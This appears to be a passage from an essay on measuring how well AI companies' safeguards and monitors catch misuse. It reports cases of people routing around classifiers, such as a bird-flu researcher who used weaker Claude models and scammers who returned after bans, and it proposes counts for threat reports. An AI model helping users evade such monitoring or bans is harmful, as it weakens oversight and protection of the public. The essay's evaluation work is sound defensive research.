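A defence can partly succeed even if a user responds by moving to a weaker model. A researcher working on dangerous changes to bird flu used Claude for several weeks, but only Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which have looser safeguards and much less scientific ability than Anthropic's stronger models. On the stronger models, Anthropic's classifiers blocked high-risk work of this kind. Anthropic estimates that Claude mostly helped with clerical work on data and study plans. If so, the safeguards prevented most of the harm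 that Claude could have contributed, even though the researcher kept an account and exchanged thousands of messages with it.

Strong safeguards on the best models achieve less against ordinary fraud, such as the invoice letters, because the criminal loses little by switching to a weaker model. A ban mainly delays the criminal. OpenAI tried to lengthen that delay in August 2026 when it acted against a scam operation in Poipet, Cambodia. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*, it banned the existing accounts and blocked new registrations.

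### Counts that companies could publish

Companies could make their threat reports much more useful by giving the same few facts for every confirmed case in a period, including unremarkable ones: the dates of the first harmful request, the first alarm and the ban; what raised that alarm; and how many harmful requests the model refused and how many it carried out. They could do this without naming anybody or describing a method. Readers could then calculate how often a monitor raised the alarm before an outsider did, and how much harm happened between the alarm and the response.

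A company could also record what each safeguard did in every confirmed case, even if another safeguard had already stopped the request. It could then use these records to calculate a version of recall on answered requests based on real misuse. The records would still leave out cases that every safeguard missed, so the company would need a way to estimate those.

One way to estimate how much misuse goes undetected is to review a random sample of sessions that no monitor flagged. Because misuse is rare, the sample has to be large. In the earlier example of a million sessions, 100 of them misuse, a monitor with 90% recall misses 10. A company that reviewed 100,000 unflagged sessions would expect to find one of those 10. It can improve its odds by sampling more heavily from traffic where misuse is more likely, but it should then publish how it chose the sample. Anthropic recently did something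 close to this when it examined 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions. It found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

An estimate based on outside evidence takes less work. Suppose researchers like those at Talos recover logs from 40 accounts that criminals used, and the AI company finds that it had already banned 10 of them. That suggests it catches about a quarter of such accounts. If it banned 200 similar accounts over the same period, the total number was probably around 800 (200 ÷ 0.25). The estimate assumes that the researchers and the company find criminals independently. Careless criminals are probably easier for both to find, in which case the company catches less than a quarter and the total is above 800.

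Companies could also test their live defences without telling the monitoring staff. Testers would open ordinary accounts and attempt realistic misuse against imitation targets, and the company would publish how many it caught and how quickly. Because the company would know about every attempt, it could calculate a real prevention rate for those tasks. The result would depend on how closely the testers behaved like criminals, and the case reports and recovered logs are the best guide to how criminals behave.

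Finally, companies could count how many banned users come back. If a company bans 100 people and later recognises 40 of them under new accounts, the bans kept at most 60 off its service, and perhaps fewer, because it won't recognise everyone who returns. If companies shared what they knew about banned users, as OpenAI did in the Kenyan case, they could also begin to count how many moved to a competitor.
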